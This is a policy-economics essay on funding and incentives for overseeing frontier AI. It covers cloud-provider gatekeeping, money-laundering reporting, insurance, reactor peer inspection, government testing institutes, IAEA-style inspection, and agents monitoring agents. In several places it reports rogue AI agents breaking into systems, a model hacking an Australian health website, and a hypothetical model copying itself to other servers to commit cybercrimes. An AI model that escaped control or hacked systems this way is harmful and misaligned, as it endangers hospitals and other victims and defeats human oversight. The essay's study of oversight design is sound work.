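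Providers can see less than this list might suggest. From billing and basic technical data, they can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power it uses. Without access to the customer's code and data, they can't tell what data it trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets. In the running example, the provider would know that the developer was running many agents, but might not know that they were breaking into a hospital. Liability would then give the provider a strong reason to worry, but it would have little information to act on.

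Heim and colleagues also expect customers to disguise their work or move it to countries with laxer rules. Several leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, which makes independent oversight harder. Google can hardly act as an outside check on itself, and if Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would lose a customer and harm its own investment. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large companies should also monitor and keep records of their in-house computing. Those records would be useful, but each company would still be monitoring itself.

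A provider that can refuse service could also abuse that power. *The New Gatekeepers*, a paper on laws that make large firms police other businesses, warns that badly designed schemes create "unaccountable authority". A cloud company that also sells AI could cite safety as a reason to cut off a competitor, so customers would need a way to appeal.

The United States already uses suppliers of computing power as gatekeepers for export control. In January 2026 the Commerce Department still did not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. In November the department issued a rule to stop this. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains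 that suppliers need a licence if they know their hardware will give companies linked to China or certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. They must also ask whether foreign data centres have such customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule covers companies in 22 countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A supplier can often learn who a customer is by asking, but finding out whether the customer's agents are safe would take much more work.

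### What banks do when they must report suspicions

Governments have tried gatekeeper duties on a large scale in banking. Since 1996, American banks have had to file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money, and they risk a fine if they miss a case. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) shows how heavy fines can make the reports useless.

1. A bank can pay to examine a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is laundering.
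2. It decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The report is too short to convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns little more than that the bank is suspicious.
3. The government investigates, putting more effort into the transfers that seem more likely to be laundering.
4. If it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It doesn't penalise false alarms.

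A bank that sees nothing suspicious will still file a report if

β·I·F > c

where β is the chance that an innocent-looking transfer is laundering after all, I is the chance that the government would find out without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of reporting. Suppose that 10% of transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, so that β is about 1.2%. Examining a transfer costs $200, reporting it costs $100, and I is 2%. The bank then reports everything if the fine exceeds about $410,000. If the fine is below about $121,000, it doesn't find examining transfers and reporting the suspicious ones worthwhile. Takáts's formulas give these results.

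| Fine | What the bank does | Share of laundering the government proves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Examines and reports nothing | 16% |
| $200,000 | Reports the 18% of transfers that look suspicious | 74% |
| $1 million | Examines and reports everything | 16% |

The government catches no more laundering with the $1 million fine than with no fine, because when the bank reports every transfer, the reports don't help the government decide where to look. The fine also leaves society worse off, since the bank now pays to examine and report every transfer.

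Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. With a $200 fee, the bank would still report selectively at fines of up to about $1.2 million, and the government could return the money to the banks as a group. He also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught and a smaller fine is enough.

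American experience up to 2004 fits the theory. In 2002, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for failure to report, and in 2004 it imposed $35 million. Reports rose steeply, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the transactions were suspicious. But the number of prosecutions also depends on prosecutors' other priorities, which changed after the attacks of September 2001.

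Evidence from Europe is mixed. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reporting rose and the quality of information fell in most countries, but not in the Netherlands. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, studied Italy from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that false alarms had probably increased and missed cases decreased. Yet Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and not only low-quality ones. Their study is better evidence on the effect of inspections because it compares changes at inspected banks with changes at others. An inspector can see how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case only gives the bank a reason to report more.

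Banks now file far more reports than when Takáts wrote. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties that year. The reports are clearly of some use, since about 12% of the investigations opened by the IRS's criminal division began with a bank's filing, usually one of these reports. But nobody knows what share of the reports helped anyone. The Government Accountability Office's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually didn't track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN couldn't tell banks which kinds to send. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rules that would let banks shift effort from lower risks to higher ones, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*.

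A cloud provider that faced heavy fines for missing dangerous customers, and no penalty for false alarms, would probably report every large training run. This over-reporting might do less damage than in banking, because there are far fewer such runs and the provider could attach its usage records. A regulator could check a random sample of reports and charge providers for the careless ones.

### How an insurer becomes a monitor

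The law makes a gatekeeper bear part of the loss, while an insurer agrees to bear it for a premium. An insurer will pay out more than it collects if it underestimates a developer's risk, and will lose the customer to a rival if it overestimates that risk. Insurers therefore come closer than most outsiders to having something to lose from both missed dangers and false alarms.

Insurance also creates *moral hazard*, because a developer that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. The insurer can make customers pay the first part of any loss, charge riskier customers more, monitor what they do, refuse to cover those who don't take certain precautions, and reject claims from those who break the terms. Insurers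 sometimes also pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

An insurer has a stake only in the losses it covers. If the law doesn't make the developer liable for a hospital's losses, the developer's insurer won't have to pay for them and has no reason to prevent them. Insurers also don't cover harm that a policyholder causes on purpose.

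Steam boiler insurance is the classic success. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold insurance together with regular visits from its own inspectors, and for much of its history it spent more on inspection than on claims. Boilers suited this arrangement because an inspector could find a corroded plate in an afternoon, the owner could replace it, and explosions were frequent enough for the insurer to learn quickly which faults mattered. An insurer of AI agents would have few disasters to learn from, and a model might be superseded within months of passing inspection.

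### Reactor owners who inspect one another

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because serious accidents are rare and could cost more than any one owner can pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large American reactor has to buy about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a stake in the safety of reactors it doesn't own.

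That stake is only about 1% per reactor, which would usually be too small to overcome free-riding. But the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed the owners that they could lose much more than their share of the bill, because another accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and lead the government to close all their plants. Within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. The institute keeps its ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, who can see which of their peers are putting them at risk. The owners' insurer, a mutual company that belongs to its customers, considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

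This pressure sometimes worked slowly. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government shut it down. That happened in 1987, after the government found that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left within months. American reactors became much more reliable over this period, but government regulation also became stricter, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the peer inspections.

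AI developers also share a reputation, and there are few enough of them that the others would notice if one didn't take part. But they compete fiercely, whereas most of the electricity companies had local monopolies and lost little by showing their plants to one another. An inspector from OpenAI could learn commercial secrets at Anthropic worth more than any safety lesson. Developers that wanted a similar institute would probably have to staff it with people who didn't work for any of them.

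### Losses larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem*, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the developer has $20 billion. A precaution that costs $50 million and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 million to society but only $20 million to the developer, so the developer will skip it.

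An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion could lower the yearly premium by $100 million if the developer took the precaution, and the developer would then take it. But a developer that can escape most of its liability through bankruptcy has no reason to buy that much cover, so the law has to require it. Trout cites evidence from environmental damage that such requirements can improve outcomes, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling. But he also notes that the possibility of bankruptcy makes precautions cheaper for a company, because if it went bankrupt it would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. This effect matters little when disaster is very unlikely.

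The problem also affects companies that use AI agents. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is lowering the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes scarce human time. If a company keeps the gains from unchecked agents while others bear part of the risk, deploying them unchecked can be its most profitable choice. Suppose that checking an agent's work costs $10,000 and prevents an average of $50,000 in losses. A company will then profit from checking only if it bears more than 20% of those losses, or more than 40% if the cost of checking doubles. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies bear the cost of extreme losses, and they expect the business of guaranteeing the results of agents' work to grow. Their argument is theoretical, but it explains why a company might stop checking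 even if its agents were no safer than before.

### Insuring frontier AI

Trout expects insurance to do little about accidents that harm a product's own customers, because customers already avoid products they know to be dangerous. He sees more potential for it in rare accidents that cause over $100 million of harm to outsiders. One of his examples is a model under test that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The break-ins by models at OpenAI and Anthropic have since made this example look less hypothetical.

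He gives several other reasons why frontier developers may take too little care on their own. They are racing for market share, safety research also benefits rivals who didn't pay for it, and founders tend to be overconfident. A single insurer covering all the major developers could correct some of this, because it would get the full benefit of any research that made its customers safer and couldn't leave the work to another insurer.

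Trout therefore recommends that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The requirement should encourage a specialised monopoly insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. The law should forbid a developer to meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because the money at risk would still be its own. Trout thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would be worse. He also favours making developers liable without proof of fault, which would make it harder for their lawyers to argue that they shouldn't pay.

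Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, although it didn't fund the paper. His employer could gain from a requirement to buy insurance, but in his proposal he accepts much of what critics say about the ordinary insurance market. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

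Competition among insurers is especially harmful when disasters are rare. An insurer that demands access to a developer's logs may lose the business to one that requires only a questionnaire, and the lenient insurer could collect premiums for ten years before its first large claim. If that claim exceeded its capital, the insurer would go bankrupt, so insurers can be judgment-proof too. A monopoly insurer wouldn't have to compete for customers. But if it were a mutual, it would be owned by the developers, who might all prefer lenient inspections, just as contributors to a pooled audit fund might. The reactor owners had a reason to be strict with one another because they had to pay for one another's accidents, and an AI mutual would need a similar rule.

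Limits on cover weaken the incentive further. If a policy pays at most $300 million, the $5 million testing programme saves the insurer only $3 million on average, so the insurer won't pay for it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. If four insurers shared a $1 billion policy equally, testing would save them $10 million in total, twice what it costs, but only $2.5 million each.

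The lack of data is a weaker objection. Insurers began covering American reactors in 1957 with almost no accident data, by pooling their capital and capping payouts at $60 million. An AI insurer could learn from near misses as well as disasters, but only if its policies required developers to disclose them.

Most of the cover on sale is for smaller risks. Specialist insurers protect businesses that sell or use AI against losses from errors such as false answers and leaked data, and some require an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to tests against its own standard, and Armilla, a Canadian firm that sells policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, assesses a customer's models before insuring them. General insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional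 clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that uses these clauses has no stake in that harm, so it has no reason to inspect a customer's AI for it.

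## Why a state would monitor a risk that falls mostly on others

An insurer can refuse to cover harm from AI, but a country can't opt out of its share of that harm. This gives its government some reason to pay for testing, though often not enough. Britain has about 3% of the world economy and the United States about a quarter. If losses fell in the same proportions, the $5 million testing programme in the running example, which is worth $100 million worldwide, would be worth $3 million to Britain and $25 million to the United States. On those figures, the United States should pay for the testing and Britain should wait for it to do so. In fact, Britain's government testing institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

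### Best shots and weakest links

Economists usually assume that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Suppose three countries put 9, 4 and 1 units of effort into protection against a danger. If their efforts add up, everybody gets 14 units. Under the best-shot rule everybody gets 9, the largest single effort, as when any one country could deflect an asteroid. Under the weakest-link rule everybody gets 1, the smallest, as when a disease survives in the country that vaccinates least and can spread again from there.

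Hirshleifer found that free-riding is worse than usual under the best-shot rule and milder under the weakest-link rule. In the best-shot case, the countries contributing 4 and 1 add nothing, so they may as well stop. In the weakest-link case, a country that cuts its effort below everyone else's lowers its own protection by the full amount of the cut, so it has little to gain by leaving the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern in the laboratory.

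In his 2007 book *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applied a similar scheme to states. He was more hopeful about goods that one country can supply alone, because countries differ so much in what they stand to gain. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he reasoned that if any one country would gain more than the whole cost of a good, somebody will probably supply it. The United States, for example, gained enough from polio vaccines to justify developing them by itself. If no single country gains that much but all of them together do, they have to share the cost, as European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN.

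Testing a model is mostly a best-shot good. If one institute finds a fault and the developer repairs it, customers in every country get the repaired model. Free-riding should therefore be worst for testing, and several countries might each hold back, hoping another will do it. Testing isn't purely a best-shot good, though, because a second institute may find different faults and can check the first one's work.

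Each country's incident reports add to what the others know, because it may have seen something they haven't. But one country's failure to report can do great harm. Barrett gives the example of SARS, a respiratory disease that spread around the world within weeks after the Chinese authorities kept the first outbreak secret. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to disclose it. A treaty on AI incidents with a fixed list of reportable events could have the same gap.

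Safety rules are closer to a weakest-link good, because a developer that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another. But not every country matters equally. Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of Barrett's book that the world can limit climate change without Monaco. It can likewise tolerate lax AI rules in a country with no large developers or data centres. Hirshleifer's reassuring result also assumes that the laxest country wants the protection. A government that uses weak rules to attract a developer gains jobs and tax revenue while bearing perhaps 1% of the risk, so it may prefer to keep its rules weak.

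Other countries could punish a country that doesn't cooperate, but Barrett explains why such threats often fail. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up a lake they share, either can answer the other's pollution by polluting again. When many countries cooperate, they would all hurt themselves by abandoning the effort in order to punish one defector, so nobody believes the threat. Other governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change even after the United States stayed out. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked better, partly because its members restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Anomaly adds that the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol had cheap substitutes.

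A group of countries could shut its markets to an AI developer that refused inspection, and it would lose little if a competitor's model were nearly as good. Those countries would lose far more by shutting out every American model, so a threat to do that would be hard to believe.

### What governments supply

| | Money | Staff | Access to models | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than three times the US centre's | Voluntary, often before release | None |
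| US centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI) | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million of a loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget; about €9 million offered in 2025 for outside technical help | More than 125 in 2025, many of whom do legal or policy work | The Commission can demand it | The Commission can fine developers or restrict models |

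The British figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*. Comparisons of the British and American institutes' budgets vary because they treat a $10 million loan differently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) counts only the yearly $10 million and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of the loan and concludes that Britain spends almost six times as much.

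The difference shows in the results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The centre may have found weaknesses that were not published. It does not lack talent, as its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment.

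Congress has kept the centre's budget at $10 million for three years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to make the centre permanent, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million, the most that committee rules allowed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told him that skilled testers can easily earn more in private companies.

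A best-shot good can be undersupplied both because money is short and because the country that would gain the most from safety would also lose the most from an adverse finding. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so its government also bears much of the lost business and political trouble when a finding delays a model.

Government evaluators depend on politicians rather than on fees from developers. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic. His successor lasted a few months. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House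 office. Critics worry that officials could now soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money.

The US government can act against a model. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the government blocked it, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. Instead, advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to influence the president. Unless that changes, even $100 million a year might do little to improve safety.

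The British institute can't order a developer to do anything either, but it has more influence within its government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the three, but most of the AI Office's staff are not testers, and it has to buy much of the technical expertise it needs.

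### What the paying country gets

If Britain cared only about its 3% share of worldwide losses, its institute would have to reduce worldwide losses by nearly $3 billion a year to justify its budget. It may do so, but the government also has other reasons for paying. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers say the spending will strengthen national security, give investors confidence, encourage businesses to adopt AI and make Britain less dependent on foreign technology. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK calls the institute a source of "technical expertise and influence" and expects the new money to give Britain more credibility abroad.

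Most of these benefits go only to the country that pays, so they work like the discounted insurance that trade unions offer only to their members. British officials learn what the next models can do before most other governments, and foreign developers have a reason to talk to Britain, which would otherwise matter little to them. The 2026 Budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will mostly protect Britain, but anything it learns about how agents escape would help other countries too.

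The American centre also does work that mainly serves its own country. Congress directed its parent agency to evaluate Chinese as well as American AI, and the centre has published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte calls the centre's evaluations part of a "regulatory toolbox" for other agencies.

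Private benefits can pull a public institute away from the shared good. A security agency that learned how to make a model break into computers might want to use the method before the developer fixed the flaw. A government that sees testing as a way to attract investment might avoid embarrassing a company about to build a laboratory there. Britain's new biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. That is three times the testing institute's yearly budget. The institute isn't the direct recipient, but ministers who depend on such gifts may be less willing to support it in a dispute with either company.

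Other countries benefit a good deal without paying. They use models that developers have fixed after British tests, and their own testers can use Inspect, the evaluation software that the British institute has offered for free since 2024. Britain and the United States have a memorandum on sharing research and model tests. Members of the international network of institutes compare methods and have tested models and agents together in several languages, which helps smaller institutes learn how to run such tests.

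But a free-rider can't choose what the supplier tests. In September it emerged that a rogue OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An institute in London has no particular reason to check whether an agent can get into Australian systems, and it may not be free to tell Australia about every weakness it finds.

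### Joint statements without a budget

Countries that don't build frontier models have started asking for more say. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Finland and Norway launched the statement on 21 September with 22 signatories, and Jefferson Public Radio later reported support from nearly 30 countries.

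None of them promised any money. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement isn't binding and doesn't create an agency or a compulsory testing regime. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, so the statement began without the countries that host most frontier developers or the country that spends most on testing them.

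Nine countries, including Britain and France, went somewhat further on 9 November when they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Nine companies also signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. The repository would make free-riding easier, but it would also let outsiders compare evaluators' work and notice careless testing.

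The promises on access are weaker. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that currently gives independent evaluators no access could argue that it is complying. The signatories also recognised the value of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration contains no budget or penalties, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

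Countries without developers have some bargaining power as customers. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that medium-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to make the largest companies follow the joint statement. But the American government may resist. In January Kratsios told Congress that the administration continues to "push back against global AI governance" at the UN and elsewhere (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

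### Inspectors with a guaranteed budget

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. More than 180 countries have agreements that allow such inspections, but most have no nuclear programme that could threaten anybody. Many rarely or never see an inspector, so the roughly 3,000 visits a year go to far fewer countries.

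Each member country must pay a share of the regular budget based mainly on its national income, and a special formula reduces what poorer members pay towards inspections. A member loses its vote if its unpaid bills reach two years' contributions. The regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, of which the United States pays about a quarter. More than a third of the budget goes to verification. The inspectors don't bill the plants they visit, so a plant can't reward a lenient inspector with more work.

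An AI inspectorate might cost about as much as the IAEA spends on verification, since five $5 million audits a year at each of six developers would cost $150 million. A country with a 0.5% share would owe $750,000, much less than the cost of building its own institute. Contributors can still pressure such a body by refusing to let its budget grow, as IAEA members did for many years.

IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, put seals and cameras on stored material, and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, run partly on a site they were visiting, because they looked only at the material Iraq had declared. In response, the IAEA drew up a supplementary agreement in 1997, since accepted by most countries, that lets inspectors visit other locations too, usually with 24 hours'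 notice. An AI inspector who tested only the models on sale would be in much the same position as the inspectors in Iraq before the war.

Countries accept inspection largely because it reassures them about their neighbours. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to offer. An AI agency would need almost the reverse arrangement, because the most dangerous models are in the United States and China, and most other countries have little to inspect. The IAEA is therefore a poor precedent for getting access to the most powerful countries, though it is a good one for sharing costs.

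A country with a duty to admit inspectors can still obstruct them by rejecting individuals. In 2023, Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Knowing this can happen may make inspectors hesitate to be the most demanding member of a team, just as an AI evaluator may fear that a developer won't let them return.

The IAEA can do little by itself about a violation. Its governing board can cut off technical assistance, and its member countries can suspend a violator's privileges by a two-thirds vote if the board recommends it. For anything stronger, the board has to report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action, and the results have varied.

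- The board reported North Korea in 1993. The Council asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.
- The board found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005, and the Council imposed sanctions at the end of 2006.
- The board reported Syria in 2011 for secretly building a reactor. Russia and China had opposed the referral, and the Council did nothing.

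A violator's risk of punishment depends on both the chance of being caught and the chance that somebody then acts. If inspectors detect 90% of violations but the UN Security Council acts on only one report in three, a violator has a 30% chance of being punished. Raising detection to 100% would add only about three percentage points. For AI, the chance of action could be close to zero, because the United States and China could each veto any measure against their own developers. Members of an AI agency would need a penalty they could impose without the Council, such as closing their markets to the offending developer.

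### Neutral countries and the problem of being believed

If Americans and Chinese don't trust each other's inspectors, they might prefer inspectors from a neutral country. But neutrality is partly a matter of reputation. China may not regard Finland or Norway, two of the countries behind the joint statement, as neutral in a dispute with the United States, because both belong to NATO.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in a 2003 article on mediation, *Which Side Are You On?*, that a mediator may not be believed if it has no preference between the parties and mainly wants to avoid a conflict.

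Suppose governments A and B are negotiating limits on AI training. A can make a modest demand, which B will accept, or a tough one. The modest demand is worth 5 to A. The tough one is worth 8 if B gives in and nothing if B walks out. A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is determined enough to walk out, so the tough demand is worth 6 on average and A prefers to make it.

Suppose a mediator knows whether B is determined. If B is, the mediator can save the talks by warning A. But a mediator who only wants the talks to succeed will give the same warning even when B would give in, because a modest demand is always safer. A expects to hear the warning either way, so it ignores it and makes the tough demand. A mediator who shares A's interests wants A to get 8 whenever possible, so it advises a modest demand only when B is determined. A can believe this mediator and does better by listening. It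 gets 8 three-quarters of the time and 5 otherwise, or 7.25 on average, and the talks never break down.

An inspector could have a similar motive. If two countries have agreed to restrain their developers, each will comply only while it believes the other is complying. An inspector that cared mostly about preserving the agreement, or its own role in it, would be tempted to report compliance whatever it found. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted to a mild form of this when they said fear of deterring future invitations had influenced how they wrote their report.

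Kydd's argument applies less strongly to inspectors than to mediators, because his mediator can offer only advice. An inspector can produce logs, measurements and samples that suspicious governments can check for themselves. If another team can rerun a test, it doesn't matter much what the first team hoped to find. The argument is stronger when an inspector has to give an opinion that nobody can easily check, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

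A neutral country would also lose something if it wrongly reported that the parties to an AI agreement were complying. Escaped AI agents could attack hospitals in Switzerland as easily as in the United States, whereas a border dispute may not affect a mediator who lives far away. This gives the Swiss a stake in preventing the harm, though a small one, since Switzerland accounts for less than 1% of the world economy.

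Studies of actual mediation don't clearly support Kydd. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2006 that impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones, but Burcu Savun found in 2008 that mediators biased towards one side were more likely to succeed, as were those with better information. Such comparisons are difficult because governments may choose different mediators for different kinds of conflict. Kydd also published a second model in 2006 that was more favorable to impartial mediators where the parties' main problem is mistrust.

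Inspections in Iraq show why an inspector can't simply take a side. The UN commission that searched for Iraqi weapons after 1991 relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and American intelligence used it to spy on Iraq. Washington found the commission's findings credible, but the spying strengthened Iraq's case for keeping the commission out. Unlike Kydd's mediator, which has to convince only the party it advises, an inspector also needs the cooperation of the party it inspects.

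The UN replaced that commission with one whose staff it employed itself, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. In early 2003 Blix's inspectors reported that they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The American government, whose vice-president had warned that inspections would provide "false comfort", invaded Iraq anyway. Its own investigators later found no stockpiles either. The inspectors were impartial, careful and right, but they failed to persuade the government that mattered most, much as Kydd would have predicted.

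One way around the problem is for each side to send its own inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years stationed outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, while their counterparts watched a plant in Utah. Each government could believe its own inspectors, who had good reason to look hard. They also had reason to be careful about accusing the other side, because a false accusation could have destroyed a treaty that both governments wanted.

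Rival inspectors may disagree, and then someone has to settle the matter. After the Korean War, a commission of "neutral nations" was supposed to check that neither side brought in more weapons. The UN side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North's side nominated communist Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members often deadlocked over violations, and their inspections ended in 1956.

Under a 1991 agreement, Brazilian inspectors check Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones through a joint agency, while the IAEA verifies both countries independently. American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's AI developers in the same way, alongside an international team. If 30 countries split the annual cost of $150 million equally, each would pay $5 million.

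The main obstacle would be protecting secrets, since a Chinese inspector at OpenAI might learn things worth far more than $150 million. Neutral countries could help develop ways of checking that don't reveal secrets. From 2007, Norway and Britain practised verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead, using equipment designed to confirm a container's contents without showing inspectors the weapon's design. Google DeepMind's double-blind test applied a similar idea to a small AI model. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other inspect its developers until there is a method that works on the largest models and on records of how a company trained and used them.

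## AI agents as monitors of other AI agents

AI agents could do much of the monitoring that human inspectors are too few or too slow to do. In a busy shared system, another agent may be the only party near enough to notice trouble in time. But checking delays the agent's own task and uses computing power that somebody has to pay for, while most of the benefit goes to others.

Suppose 1,000 agents with different owners share an online marketplace for software components. One component in twenty is harmful, and each harmful one costs the owners $40 in total. Checking a component costs 10 cents in computing and saves the owners $2 on average. But the owner whose agent does the check gets only a thousandth of that saving, or 0.2 cents, so the free-rider problem returns.

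An AI agent has no money to lose, so the stakes belong to its owner. Because the agent's behaviour depends on its training and instructions, it might monitor or punish other agents even when its owner gains nothing. Researchers have looked for this behaviour by having language models play the same experimental games as people.

### Paying to punish

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 1,017 adults with 4,068 simulated participants run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points could accept the division or wipe out the divider's earnings, which required giving up a number of points that varied from 0 to 9.

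All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 40% of the time, o3-mini would punish about 89% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 97%.

People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models came closer to applying a fixed rule. Their punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed about level, and the price affected it less. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar game with five models and 54 people and concluded that models do respond to both unfairness and cost. The two teams share members, so the difference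 in emphasis probably reflects the choice of models more than a dispute.

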